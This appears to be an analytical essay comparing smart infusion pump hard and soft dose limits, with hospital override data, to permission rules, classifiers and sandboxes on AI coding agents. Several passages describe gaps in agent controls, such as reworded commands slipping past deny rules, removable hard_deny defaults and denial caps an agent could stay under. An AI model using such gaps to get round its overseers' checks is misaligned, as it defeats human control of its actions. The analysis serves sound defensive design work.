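# What Smart Infusion Pump Hard and Soft Limits Teach About AI Agent Guardrails

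## How infusion pumps and AI agents are kept within limits

An infusion pump is a bedside machine that delivers fluid or medicine into a patient's vein at a programmed rate. A smart infusion pump also has software, called the dose error reduction system (DERS), that compares the dose a nurse enters with limits the hospital has loaded onto the pump, and raises an alert if the dose falls outside them. If the dose is outside a soft limit, the pump shows a warning, and the nurse can confirm the dose and continue. The nurse cannot override a hard limit. Hospitals have used smart pumps for more than twenty years, and the pumps log their alerts, so there is a long record of how people respond to both kinds of limit.

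AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands or sending data over a network, and some of these actions can destroy or leak data. Developers have therefore put checks between the model and the machine. Some checks pause the action for approval, much like a soft limit, and others block it outright, much like a hard limit. Whether the hospital evidence applies to agents depends on how closely the two systems match in detail.

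### Why pumps acquired limits

Before the 1970s, nurses gave intravenous medicines by gravity and adjusted the drip by hand, according to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026). Early pumps let staff set only a rate in milliliters per hour. Manufacturers later made pumps more flexible. *"Smart Pump" Technology Reduces Errors* (Reves, 2003) describes general-purpose pumps that could deliver anything from a drop or two an hour to more than a liter, a 10,000-fold range. Staff might use the same pump on a 200-kilogram adult and then on a 600-gram premature infant, and the pump did not flag doses that were absurd for either patient.

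Reves gathered fatal cases from published reports and professional meetings. In one, someone entered morphine as 90 milligrams an hour when the order was for 9.0. In another, in a neonatal unit, a rate that should have gone from 3.2 to 3.4 milliliters an hour went to 304. In a third, the order for nitroglycerin was in micrograms per minute, but the nurse programmed micrograms per kilogram per minute, so the pump multiplied the dose by the patient's weight and delivered 60 times too much. Entering the wrong concentration can also cause an overdose. If the concentration entered is a tenth of the real one, the pump runs ten times too fast. Reves traced each of these errors to a single wrong entry or button press.

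The Joint Commission's *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), an alert from the body that accredits most US hospitals, still included mistakes with decimal points, weights and units among the most common programming errors, along with picking the wrong drug from the list.

The push for limits came partly from advice to buyers. Reves reports that in 2002 ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, began to rate any pump without dose limits "Not Recommended", and that only 5 of the 26 devices it tested met the new standard. One manufacturer, Alaris, sold its limit-checking software under the name Guardrails, long before AI developers used the word. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine named smart pumps as a way to reduce medication errors. Adoption was quick by hospital standards. *Infusion Pumps* (Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, 2020) cites American Society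 of Health-System Pharmacists figures showing that 44% of US hospitals used smart pumps in 2007 and 72.9% in 2013. By 2021 the Joint Commission wrote that most hospitals had invested in them, although its own standards did not require hospitals to use the pumps' dose error reduction systems.

### Programming one infusion

The limits are stored in the drug library, the hospital's list of medicines, concentrations and dose limits. The pharmacy department typically manages it, with advice from the wards and a committee of doctors and pharmacists. The library has a separate section for each care area, since a dose that is routine in adult intensive care could kill a newborn.

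To give noradrenaline, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure, the nurse switches on the pump and chooses a care area, and the pump loads that area's drug list and settings. (Some pumps have an anesthesia mode for the operating room, with its own drugs and alerts. On the model that Reves describes, unplugging the power cord to move the patient to recovery switches the pump back to the ordinary settings.) The nurse then selects noradrenaline and a listed concentration. The library gives the unit as micrograms per kilogram per minute, so the pump needs the patient's weight. The pump does not accept a weight for drugs whose dose does not depend on it, which prevents the nitroglycerin error. It can also detect that the same drug is already running on another channel.

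Last comes the dose, and the pump turns it into a flow:

rate (mL/h) = dose (mcg/kg/min) × weight (kg) × 60 ÷ concentration (mcg/mL)

For a 70-kilogram patient, a dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and a concentration of 60 micrograms per milliliter, the flow rate is 7 milliliters an hour. The flow rate rises in proportion to both dose and weight, so a dose ten times too high gives a flow ten times too high, and a nurse who enters this patient's weight in pounds, 154, gets 15.4 milliliters an hour.

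Before the infusion starts, the DERS compares the dose with the library. The Bogotá hospital set its upper hard limit for noradrenaline at 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Suppose it also had a soft limit of 0.5. An entry of 0.1 produces no alert, and the infusion begins. An entry of 0.6 produces a soft-limit alert. The nurse can then change the dose or override the alert by confirming the dose. If a misplaced decimal point turns 0.1 into 1.0, the entry exceeds the hard limit and the pump blocks the infusion. Libraries can also include lower limits, because too little of a drug can do harm.

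A hard limit blocks any dose above it in the same way, whether the excess is small or enormous. Among real attempts in Bogotá, Narváez-Martínez and colleagues found blocked noradrenaline doses ranging from 0.9, just over the limit, to 280, which is almost certainly a typing error. For the sedative midazolam, the limit was 15 milligrams an hour and the highest blocked attempt was 200.

Some pumps also check the size of a change, and show a rate-change alert when a nurse adjusts a running infusion by more than a set proportion. This check is meant to catch entries like the jump from 3.2 to 304 in the neonatal unit. A hospital can attach a clinical advisory to a drug, which is a note about how to give it that appears whatever the dose.

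Official sources differ on what a nurse can do after a hard-limit refusal. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says a hard stop prevents the infusion unless the user reprograms the pump. The Joint Commission describes two options, reprogramming within the limits or running the medicine as a basic infusion outside the dose error reduction system (DERS). The Joint Commission's account is the better guide to practice. In basic mode, the pump runs outside the drug library and has a flow rate but no drug name, so it has no dose limits to apply. Hard limits therefore apply only to infusions run through the library, and in Bogotá about a third of the 35,738 infusions in 2023 ran outside it.

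In the last step, the pump logs the alert and what the user did next, and the hospital can collect these records from all its pumps. An early set that Reves cites covers 135 pumps over roughly three months, with 40,644 infusion starts, 693 alerts and 158 changes to the programming after an alert. The Bogotá logs for 2023 contain 9,995 overrides and 5,589 hard-limit blocks. When a nurse lowers a dose after a warning, the log cannot show whether the first dose would have hurt anyone.

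### One action by an AI agent

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are AI agents that write and run software for developers. If a developer asks Claude Code to clean up a project, the model might decide to run a force push, a command that overwrites the shared copy of the project on a server and can erase colleagues' work.

The model cannot act on the computer directly. It produces a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and the command to run, and the surrounding program determines what happens to it. Anthropic states in its documentation that this program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Written instructions such as "never force push" influence what the model attempts but do not change what the program allows.

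Claude Code first checks a tool call against rules written by a user or an administrator. Deny rules block the call, ask rules force a permission prompt, and allow rules let the call run without one. Claude Code checks them in that order and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic says that in *auto mode*, described below, standing permissions of this kind let most actions through without review.

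If no rule settles the matter, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, the developer sees the proposed command and can approve or reject it, and in many cases can also approve similar commands in advance. In auto mode, a second model, called an action classifier, allows or blocks the call instead. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, explains that prompts for every file change and command kept developers from starting a long task and walking away, and that some developers responded by turning the checks off altogether. The classifier was meant as a compromise between constant prompts and no checks. Interactive sessions in current versions start in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic, so a model is now usually the first to review a risky action.

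The classifier would block the force push by default. A general request to clean up does not count as permission, but "force-push this branch" does. The model receives the reason for the block and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer.

Claude Code users can add another layer by turning on a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict which files a command can change and which network addresses it can reach. Rules match the text of a command, which is easy to vary. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule against commands beginning "git push" misses the same push with an option inserted between the two words. A sandbox restricts the running process, however the model phrased the command.

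OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls on Codex, a sandbox that limits what the agent can technically do and an approval policy that determines when it must stop and ask. By default, commands have no network access and can write only inside the current workspace. Actions within those limits run without review. To go beyond them, the agent requests approval from the user or, if the user has chosen this, from a separate reviewer agent. OpenAI says it keeps the two agents separate because the main one is trained to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, after a denial Codex tells the main agent to find a materially safer route or to stop and ask. It ends the turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

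Both products also have a bypass mode, a setting in which an agent's tool calls run without a permission prompt or an action classifier. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") lists full access as a mode alongside asking for approval and automatic review. With full access, the agent can edit any file and use the network without approval. Anthropic recommends Claude Code's bypass mode only for isolated environments such as containers, where the agent cannot damage the host machine.

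Once a tool call passes the checks, the program runs it and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. Records are less complete than on a pump. Codex can send an organization a record of each approval or denial, including whether the decision came from a person or the configuration, but this export is off by default.

### Passing a limit and changing it

The terms "hard" and "soft" conflate whether anybody can get past a limit at the moment of use with who can change it beforehand. A limit is overridable if someone can get past it at the moment of use and absolute if nobody can, though the owner of an absolute limit may be free to change it in advance.

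When a nurse uses the pump's drug library, they cannot override a hard limit, such as 0.8 micrograms of noradrenaline. The pharmacy committee could raise that limit to 1.0 in the next library update, and the pump would then allow the doses of 0.9 that it had previously blocked. The committee also sets the soft limits, which the nurse can override by confirming the dose. Neither the nurse nor the committee can change a few other constraints, such as the pump's maximum flow rate, which the manufacturer sets.

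Claude Code uses nearly the same terms as infusion pumps. Its classifier has a `soft_deny` list, which covers destructive actions such as force pushes, and a `hard_deny` list, whose built-in rule forbids data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go). According to Anthropic, a clear instruction from the user can lift a soft block but not a hard one. But both lists are prose in a settings file, and a user who writes a new `hard_deny` list without the marker that keeps the defaults removes the built-in rule. Users therefore cannot override the hard limit during a session, but they can delete it beforehand.

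Organizations can close that gap by having administrators distribute managed settings, whose entries developers cannot remove. Even then, a developer's own exception can override an organization's soft block, so Anthropic advises companies to use managed deny rules for anything that must never run. Outside such managed setups, an extension the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule would refuse.

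OpenAI's *Managed configuration* makes the same distinction in different terms. Users cannot override requirements, but they can change managed defaults during a session, and the defaults return at the next launch. A requirement can mark a command as "forbidden" or as "prompt", the closest Codex equivalents of a hard and a soft limit. OpenAI applies a similar scheme to its own staff's use of Codex, with a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. When requirements come from OpenAI's servers, Codex looks for a valid stored copy and otherwise tries to download one. If both fail, Codex runs without those requirements, so even the hard limits in them are not enforced.

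A limit can also be easy to override but hard to remove. Claude Code normally shows a prompt before running a command that would delete the user's home directory, even in bypass mode. The user can override this limit by approving the deletion on the spot. Removing the prompt itself requires setting a variable with "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY" in its name before the program starts, and nothing in a settings file can remove it.

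AI agents differ from hospital pumps in two ways that look serious. First, a nurse cannot edit the drug library, whereas a developer working alone both uses an agent and controls its limits. Separating these roles is standard in hospitals but optional for agents. Second, a nurse who overrides a pump's limit is judging a dose they entered themselves, whereas with an agent, the model proposes the action and a person or a classifier clears it. If a developer tells Claude Code to wait for a review before deploying, the model's own conclusion that the review has happened does not lift the block.

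The table below pairs parts of infusion pumps (left) with parts of AI agents (middle). Each row is a hypothesis that what hospitals learned about the pump part tells us something about the agent part. The right-hand column gives a reason it might not.

| Smart infusion pump | AI agent | Why the match may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed dose | Tool call | A dose is a number with a unit; a tool call is text that can take many forms |
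| Drug library | Permission rules and lists of trusted destinations | A committee owns the library; the user may own the rules |
| DERS | Rule matching, then a person or an action classifier | Comparing two numbers is mechanical; people and classifiers misjudge |
| Soft limit | Permission prompt or `soft_deny` rule | Nurses override their own entries; developers approve a model's |
| Hard limit | Managed deny rule, `hard_deny` rule or sandbox | A reworded command may slip past a deny rule |
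| Basic mode | Bypass mode | Basic mode has no dose limits; deny rules still apply in Claude Code's bypass mode |
| Alert log | Session transcripts and exported decision records | Codex does not export its records by default |

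## Setting a dose limit, and which errors it can detect

Hospitals get little official help in choosing dose limits. For *Get Smart, Canada* (2023), Sproul and Newman surveyed people who manage smart pumps in Canadian hospitals and received 55 full or partial replies. They note that neither Canada's accreditation body nor the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit that publishes pump guidelines, gives specific steps for building a drug library. Pharmacists set the limits at 92% of the respondents' sites, and nurses shared the job at 62%. *Variability in Intravenous Medication Practices* compared the drug libraries of 100 hospitals using one manufacturer's pumps and found that dose limits varied substantially between them.

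The Joint Commission relays ISMP's advice that two people should separately check every library entry, including its units, concentration and limits. That should catch a mistyped limit, but two careful people can still agree on a limit that is too high or too low.

### The Helsinki tests

*Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen et al., 2022) describes how Helsinki University Hospital chose limits for a 29-bed neonatal intensive care unit and tested them before using them.

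They started with the 601 medication error reports that the unit's staff had filed in 2018 and 2019. Of these, 21 involved a wrong infusion rate, and 15 of the 21 errors led to an overdose, the largest 12 times the intended dose. Only 11 reports gave enough detail to show how the error happened. Six described decimal-point errors, three in the order and three at the pump, and five of those six made the infusion ten times too fast. In two other cases, staff mixed up the rates of two infusions.

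The researchers set each soft limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose, which a neonatologist helped determine. The extra 10% leaves room for rounding, and earlier work in pediatric intensive care had used the same margin to define a dosing error. The researchers set no hard limits because some patients need more than the usual maximum.

Two researchers then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 and 3.5 kilograms. They used four drugs: fentanyl, an opioid; noradrenaline and dopamine, which raise blood pressure; and a dilute heparin flush, which keeps the line from clotting. They entered the usual doses first, then two, five and ten times those rates, and finally ran each drug at rates meant for the others.

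| Test | Programmings | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | 32 | 0 |
| Two-fold error | 32 | 12 |
| Five-fold error | 32 | 26 |
| Ten-fold error | 32 | 32 |
| Another drug's rate | 98 | 24 |

The pumps raised alerts for 70 of the 96 two-, five- and ten-fold errors (73%). The test used equal numbers of each size, so this percentage does not estimate the share of real errors the pumps would flag. No usual dose raised an alert, but this was expected, because a limit 10% above the highest usual dose can flag a usual dose only if the library contains a mistake.

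### Why small errors on small doses go unnoticed

Simple arithmetic explains the results. Suppose a nurse intends a dose *d* but enters *k* times as much, and the upper limit is *L*. The pump raises an alert only if

k × d > L

so a k-fold error goes unnoticed whenever the intended dose is at or below L/k. The pump has no record of *d*, only of the number entered.

For fentanyl, usual doses in Helsinki ranged from 0.5 to 2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, and the limit was 2.2. For a doubling, L/k is 1.1, so the pump raises an alert only if the intended dose was above 1.1. Doubling a dose of 0.5 or 1 gives no alert, but doubling a dose of 2 gives 4 and raises one. For a five-fold error, L/k is 0.44, which is below the lowest usual dose, so a five-fold error on any usual dose raises an alert.

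Dividing the limit by the lowest usual dose therefore gives the size of error above which the pump will raise an alert at every usual dose:

| Drug | Lowest usual dose | Soft limit | Errors above this size always raise an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heparin flush | 0.36 units/h | 0.66 | 1.8-fold |
| Fentanyl | 0.5 mcg/kg/h | 2.2 | 4.4-fold |
| Noradrenaline | 0.1 mcg/kg/min | 0.55 | 5.5-fold |
| Dopamine | 2 mcg/kg/min | 16.5 | 8.3-fold |

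Heparin flush has a narrow dose range, so even doubled doses raised an alert. Dopamine has a wide range, and five times its lowest usual dose is 10, an ordinary dose for another baby. All four figures in the last column are below ten, so the pumps flagged every ten-fold error. But if a drug's highest usual dose were ten times its lowest, pumps using the Helsinki formula would not flag a ten-fold error on the lowest dose.

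A dose within the usual range can still do harm. *Safe Use of Smart Pumps* (Hospital Prescriber's Letter, 2023) gives the example of a standard 1-gram dose of the antibiotic vancomycin for a patient whose blood level of the drug is already critically high.

The pump caught mix-ups least often because the size of the error was a matter of chance. Fentanyl run at another drug's rate triggered an alert in 15 of 32 tests, since fentanyl normally runs slowly and the other rates often exceeded its limit. The other three drugs together triggered one in only 9 of 66 tests. Some of the errors that passed were large. If a 1-kilogram baby should get dopamine at 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute and the nurse enters the rate for the lowest fentanyl dose, the baby gets about a sixth of the intended dopamine. The Helsinki library had only upper limits, so it could not flag an underdose.

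### Tighter and looser limits

One response is to lower the limit, but a lower limit also interrupts correct doses. For the three fentanyl doses tested in Helsinki, the choices look like this:

| Limit (mcg/kg/h) | Correct doses that raise an alert | Doublings missed | Five-fold errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 and 2 | None | None |
| 1.1 | 2 | Of 0.5 | None |
| 2.2 (Helsinki) | None | Of 0.5 and 1 | None |
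| 3.3 | None | Of 0.5 and 1 | Of 0.5 |
| 4.4 | None | Of 0.5, 1 and 2 | Of 0.5 |

To flag every doubling, the hospital would have to set the limit below 1.0, and then two of the three correct doses would also raise an alert. No single limit avoids both problems, because twice a low dose equals a correct higher dose. Hospital Prescriber's Letter warns that staff may have to program the pump manually, without its checks, if the permitted range is too narrow, and that too wide a range can let an error through.

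On this table, 2.2 looks better than 3.3, since neither limit interrupts a usual dose and 2.2 misses fewer errors. The choice is harder on a real ward because patients do not all stay within the usual range. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) studied three years of pump records from a neonatal unit in Cincinnati. Staff tried to exceed an upper soft limit 10,168 times, and many of those doses were only 20 to 50% above it. With a fentanyl limit of 2.2, those doses would be about 2.6 to 3.3. A hospital that moved its limit to 3.3 would avoid those alerts but miss a five-fold error on the lowest dose.

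Very large errors are easier to distinguish from legitimate treatment, so a hospital can set a soft limit close to the usual range and a hard limit well above it, where few correct doses fall. In Cincinnati, 60% of the medicines and fluids in the pump library had an upper hard limit. The pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed these limits, some at 7 to 29 times the maximum.

### Limits by weight and care area

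A hospital can reduce the trade-off by narrowing the group of patients a limit covers. Weight matters most for newborns. At the weaker of Helsinki's two fentanyl concentrations, the limit of 2.2 micrograms per kilogram per hour is 0.44 milliliters an hour for a 1-kilogram baby and 1.54 for a 3.5-kilogram baby. If the hospital had fixed the limit at 1.54 milliliters an hour for everyone, the smaller baby could have received 7.7 micrograms per kilogram per hour without an alert, nearly four times the highest usual dose.

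In Helsinki, weight alone did not separate all the babies who needed different limits. Babies born before 37 weeks normally received at most 1 microgram of fentanyl per kilogram per hour, half the maximum for babies born at term, but both groups had the same limit of 2.2. A nurse could therefore double a premature baby's highest usual dose without seeing a warning. A separate limit of 1.1 for premature babies, set by the same formula, would have detected that error, but not a doubling from 0.5 to 1.

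Sproul and Newman found that 92% of their respondents divided their libraries by care area and 70% by age. They also cite a 2017 ISMP survey of US pump users, in which 89% reported dividing libraries by care area and 47% by weight. NursingCenter's *Medication Safety* (2022), a summary of the ISMP guidelines, recommends tailoring the divisions to patient type, severity of illness and weight.

Each division gives the nurse something else to get right. If a nurse on an ordinary ward selects the intensive care list, the pump applies intensive care limits. If the nurse enters too high a weight, the pump calculates too fast a flow, and the dose per kilogram on the screen still looks normal. *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times* describes pumps that support up to 30 care areas and can apply hard and soft limits to patient weight. In a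 neonatal care area, an upper weight limit of 6 kilograms would flag a 3.5-kilogram baby whose weight was entered in pounds, as 7.7. The same mistake is harder to flag for an adult, because a 70-kilogram patient would be entered as 154, which is also a believable weight in kilograms.

### Limits on the size of a change

Once an infusion is running, a rate-change alert can compare a new entry with the current rate, which is a better guide than a general range. If a nurse raises a baby's fentanyl from 0.5 to 1.0 micrograms, a 50% limit on increases would flag the change, even though the new dose is far below the dose limit of 2.2.

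The case for such limits comes largely from Intermountain Healthcare in Utah, where intensive care pumps had no built-in dose-checking software. Staff connected the pumps to a central server, which checked starting doses and later increases for high-risk drugs. An early report, *Pump Alerting Software* (Pharmacy Purchasing & Products, 2008), describes limits based on percentage increases over the last running rate. If a nurse did not correct an excessive entry within 30 seconds, every computer screen in the unit showed an alert. In the first 13 months, the system produced 657 alerts, and the team linked 56 of them directly to improved safety.

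*Enhanced Notification of Infusion Pump Programming Errors* (Evans, Carlson and colleagues, 2010) reports a longer trial in a 24-bed unit, with limits for 23 drugs. Over 22.5 months, 25,040 pump doses produced 970 alerts. A pharmacist who had helped develop the system followed up each alert and judged that 137 had prevented potential harm. The team attributed 104 of these to rate changes and 33 to the first programming of a drug. In a typical case, a nurse meant to lower a fentanyl infusion from 100 to 75 micrograms an hour but entered 75 milliliters an hour, which came to 750 micrograms an hour. The patient received an extra 8.5 micrograms before staff corrected the pump.

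Small details of these limits greatly affected the number of alerts. The system at first flagged any dopamine increase of 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute or more, but the cardiovascular team always raised the dose in steps of exactly 5. Evans and colleagues reduced the false alerts by changing the rule to "more than 5". Still, 30% of dopamine doses in the trial raised an alert, and the pharmacist judged that none of these alerts had prevented harm, compared with 71% of the fentanyl alerts.

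A larger dataset shows how often rate-change limits can interrupt users. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 13.7 million infusions from 90 institutions. Souza, Mourad and their colleagues all work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer. Rate-change alerts occurred 20.3 times per 100 infusions run through the library, about twice as often as soft-limit alerts, and users overrode 97.8% of them. Users changed the programming after the remaining 55,601 alerts, but the records cannot show how many of those entries were dangerous. The Utah figures are more favorable, perhaps because that team covered only selected drugs, ignored decreases and gave nurses 30 seconds to fix their own slips.

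A limit on relative change also has gaps. It cannot check the first dose, because there is no earlier rate to compare it with, and it does not stop a series of smaller increases. With a 50% limit, four increases of 40% would take fentanyl from 0.5 to 1.9 without an alert. Hospitals therefore also need a limit on the dose itself.

### Numeric caps on AI agents

Developers can put similar limits on an AI agent by capping the money it spends, the records it deletes or the requests it sends. The same arithmetic applies, but these limits usually work less well than dose limits because an agent's normal actions vary in size far more than the doses of one drug.

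Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds, which normally range from $5 to $500, and uses the Helsinki formula to cap each refund at $550. If the agent adds a zero to a $40 refund, it pays out $400, which is under the cap. The cap allows the same mistake on any refund of $55 or less. Because the smallest normal refund is $5, an error is certain to exceed the cap only if it multiplies the refund by more than 110. The shop could catch more errors by setting a separate cap for each type of product, for the same reason that hospitals have care areas, or by comparing the refund with the price the customer paid.

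A cap on single actions also does not limit the total. Twenty refunds of $500 come to $10,000, and none of them breaks the limit. A pump's dose limit is already an amount per hour or per minute, but a tool call has no built-in period, so an agent needs a second cap on the total per hour or per session.

Claude Code and Codex instead cap the number of refusals. These caps should stop an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions. But if Codex's reviewer denied every sixth request, the agent would never reach Codex's limits of three denials in a row or ten in fifty reviews, and it could continue indefinitely. Neither cap counts harmful actions that the classifier or reviewer wrongly allowed.

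Developers could test caps the way the Helsinki team tested dose limits. Before anyone relies on a cap, they would collect an agent's normal actions, multiply their sizes by two, five and ten, and count the alerts. To test whether the cap catches mix-ups, they would send actions of normal size to the wrong place.

I would expect a numeric cap to fail that last test almost completely.

Deleting 40 old records from a test database and deleting 40 live customer records are actions of the same size. A force push that erases colleagues' work is a single command, and an agent can leak a customer list in a single request. On a pump, mixing up fentanyl and dopamine sometimes raises an alert by luck, because the two drugs normally run at different rates. Record counts have no such differences unless the developer sets different limits, such as 1,000 deletions in the test database and none in the live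 one. Separate limits still miss the error when the agent deletes the wrong 40 records in a database where it is allowed to delete. To detect that error, the software would have to compare the deletions with the records the user asked the agent to delete.

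## How often soft limits are overridden, and what an override means

A soft limit protects a patient only if the nurse changes a wrong dose after seeing the warning. Pump logs suggest that nurses usually override the warning by confirming the dose. Souza and colleagues say high override rates often mean the alerts were unnecessary, for instance because a nurse was raising a dose on purpose. Melton and colleagues say these rates cast doubt on nurses' ability to recognize the alerts that matter. Either explanation could account for a high override rate, and pump logs do not contain the evidence needed to choose between them.

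### Ninety institutions

The largest dataset comes from Souza and colleagues, all Baxter employees. Ninety institutions in a program that analyzes pump performance supplied 99 sets of records for one type of pump. The records run from January 2014 to September 2020, so even the newest were about six years old when the study appeared in September 2026. Of the 13.7 million infusions, 13.2 million used the drug library.

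Users overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of rate-change alerts, or 96.4% of the two together. These are averages in which each set of records counts equally, whatever its size. The raw totals give nearly the same rates:

| Type of alert | Alerts | Followed by a change (approx.) | Rate of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft limit | 1,256,976 | 80,650 | 1 in 16 |
| Rate change | 2,574,738 | 55,600 | 1 in 46 |
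| Both | 3,831,714 | 136,250 | 1 in 28 |

Hospitals differ more than their override rates suggest. The overall rate had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, so most hospitals fell between roughly 94.7% and 98.1%. At a hospital with a 94.7% override rate, users change the programming after 5.3% of alerts, nearly three times the 1.9% at a hospital with a 98.1% rate.

Souza and colleagues also count "good catches", alerts that led to reprogramming, and report an average of one for every 34.5 library infusions. Hard-limit alerts made up 68% of them. But the study counts every hard-limit alert as a good catch by definition, which would include cases where a nurse left the drug library and ran the same dose in basic mode. The 68% therefore doesn't measure how many errors hard limits prevented. Excluding hard-limit alerts, there was one reprogramming for every 97 library infusions.

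Baxter has an interest in making pumps look effective, and this definition of a good catch serves that interest. The override rates are less favorable to the product, so there is less reason to doubt them.

The pumps raised 33 alerts per 100 library infusions. One infusion can raise several alerts, so the share of infusions with an alert was probably smaller than the roughly one third that Souza and colleagues report. In the Cincinnati neonatal unit that Melton and colleagues studied, pumps raised about 6 alerts per 100 infusions, but only 2.5% of infusions had any alert.

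### A few patients and many alerts

The Cincinnati unit had 59 beds and treated the most seriously ill newborns. It began using smart pumps from another manufacturer, Becton Dickinson, in January 2014, with a library of 158 medications. Melton and colleagues analyzed the pump records for 2014 to 2016, but only for continuously infused drugs, because these tend to carry the highest risk. The data included more than 370,000 infusion starts, although some records from late 2015 were missing because of a data transmission problem.

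Nurses overrode 8,075 of the 10,168 alerts for exceeding an upper soft limit (79%). They canceled the infusion after 1,724 alerts and reprogrammed it after 369, so they did not override about one alert in five. In the Baxter data, the share for soft limits was one in 16, but the patients, drugs and pumps all differed, so Cincinnati's nurses were not necessarily more careful. Nurses overrode a smaller share of the alerts for doses below a lower soft limit, 3,500 of 5,358 (65%).

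The 15,720 alerts come to about 14 a day across the whole unit, which is few for intensive care. Nurses in neonatal intensive care hear 12 to 16 alarms an hour from patient monitors, according to research that Melton and colleagues cite.

The alerts clustered heavily, however. Of the infusions that raised any alert, 51% raised exactly one, while 17% raised between 4 and 34 each. In one month, a single patient accounted for 75% of the unit's alerts, including 412 of the 523 for midazolam and all 415 for hydromorphone, an opioid. Repeated alerts typically involved patients who needed far more than the usual dose, most commonly at the end of life, after large increases in sedatives and painkillers. The pumps could not allow for an individual patient's needs, so they repeated the warning.

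Clustered alerts distort the override rate because one medical decision can appear in the log as hundreds of overrides. Suppose a unit has 1,000 alerts in a month, 750 of them from one dying patient, and nurses rightly override all 750. If they override half of the other 250, the unit's override rate is 87.5%, although the rate for all other patients combined is 50%.

Repeated warnings may also endanger the patient whose infusion triggers them. If a nurse has already confirmed the same morphine warning 30 times, a mistaken increase brings up that warning again, and nothing distinguishes the mistake from the earlier entries unless it also triggers a hard limit or a rate-change alert.

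Melton and colleagues looked for signs of alert fatigue over the three years. Nurses overrode 71.4% of all alerts in 2014 and 76.4% in 2016, which the researchers suggest may reflect some desensitization. A simpler explanation is that the mix of alerts changed. In their data, alerts for exceeding an upper soft limit, which nurses overrode more often than other alerts, grew from 40% of the total in 2014 to 77% in 2016. If nurses had overridden each type of alert at its three-year average rate throughout, this shift alone would have raised the overall rate from about 70% to 76%. The increase is therefore not evidence of alert fatigue, although fatigue may still have occurred.

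### What the logs count in Riyadh and Bogotá

Hospitals' override figures are hard to compare because their logs count different things. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* (Waterson, Al-Jaber and colleagues, 2020) covers a large hospital in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, with 2,044 pumps from Becton Dickinson, which also contributed to the research. Soft-limit overrides made up 48.7% of the 290,807 alerts in a year's records. Because that total also includes hard-limit alerts, canceled infusions and a large group of other alerts, the percentage is not an override rate and can't be compared directly with the much higher Baxter figure.

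Nurses in Riyadh canceled 44,721 infusions. Waterson and colleagues attributed 22% of the cancellations to choosing the wrong drug and 19% to choosing the wrong dose. In the other 58%, they found no sign of an error. The doctor might have stopped the treatment, or the IV line might have failed. Most of the Cincinnati alerts that nurses did not override also ended in cancellation, so some of those may not have been errors either.

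Narváez-Martínez and colleagues do not report how many soft-limit alerts in Bogotá led to a change, so nobody can calculate an override rate. Their counts do show that overrides varied by drug. Nurses made 556 overrides in 409 infusions of dobutamine, which strengthens the heartbeat, and only 17 in 591 infusions of midazolam, a nearly fifty-fold difference per infusion. The hospital probably set the two drugs' limits differently, or staff adjusted dobutamine more often. A difference in vigilance is an unlikely explanation because the same intensive care units used both drugs.

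### Two wards with the same override rate

Two hypothetical wards each get 1,000 soft-limit alerts, 50 for real errors and 950 for correct doses. Nurses on Ward A read every alert and correct all 50 errors. Nurses on Ward B confirm nearly every dose without reading the alert, and correct an error only by chance.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors corrected | 50 | 3 |
| Real errors overridden | 0 | 47 |
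| Correct doses changed | 20 | 67 |
| Correct doses overridden | 930 | 883 |
| Override rate | 93% | 93% |

In general, the override rate is

e × m + (1 − e) × c

where e is the share of alerts that concern real errors, m is the share of those errors that nurses override, and c is the share of alerts on correct doses that they override. Vigilance is a matter of m, which is 0% on Ward A and 94% on Ward B. A pump log gives only the total, and many combinations of e, m and c produce the same total.

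The override rate limits how many errors nurses can have corrected. If they overrode 93% of 1,000 alerts, they changed 70 entries and so corrected at most 70 errors. If 200 of the alerts had concerned real errors, nurses would have left at least 130 uncorrected.

Applying this to a real hospital requires an estimate of how many alerts concern real errors. In the Utah trial by Evans and colleagues, a pharmacist judged that 14% of alerts had prevented potential harm. If 14% of the Baxter alerts had concerned real errors, users would have missed at least about three-quarters of them. But the Utah system was more selective, so the share of real errors among the Baxter alerts may have been much lower.

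### Clinical review of overridden alerts

Clinicians can check patients' records to see whether each override was justified. Some of the most detailed reviews cover prescribing alerts, which hospital software shows to a doctor who orders an unusual dose. These alerts come earlier than pump alerts, and the person who sees them usually chose the dose, whereas a nurse at a pump is often carrying out someone else's order.

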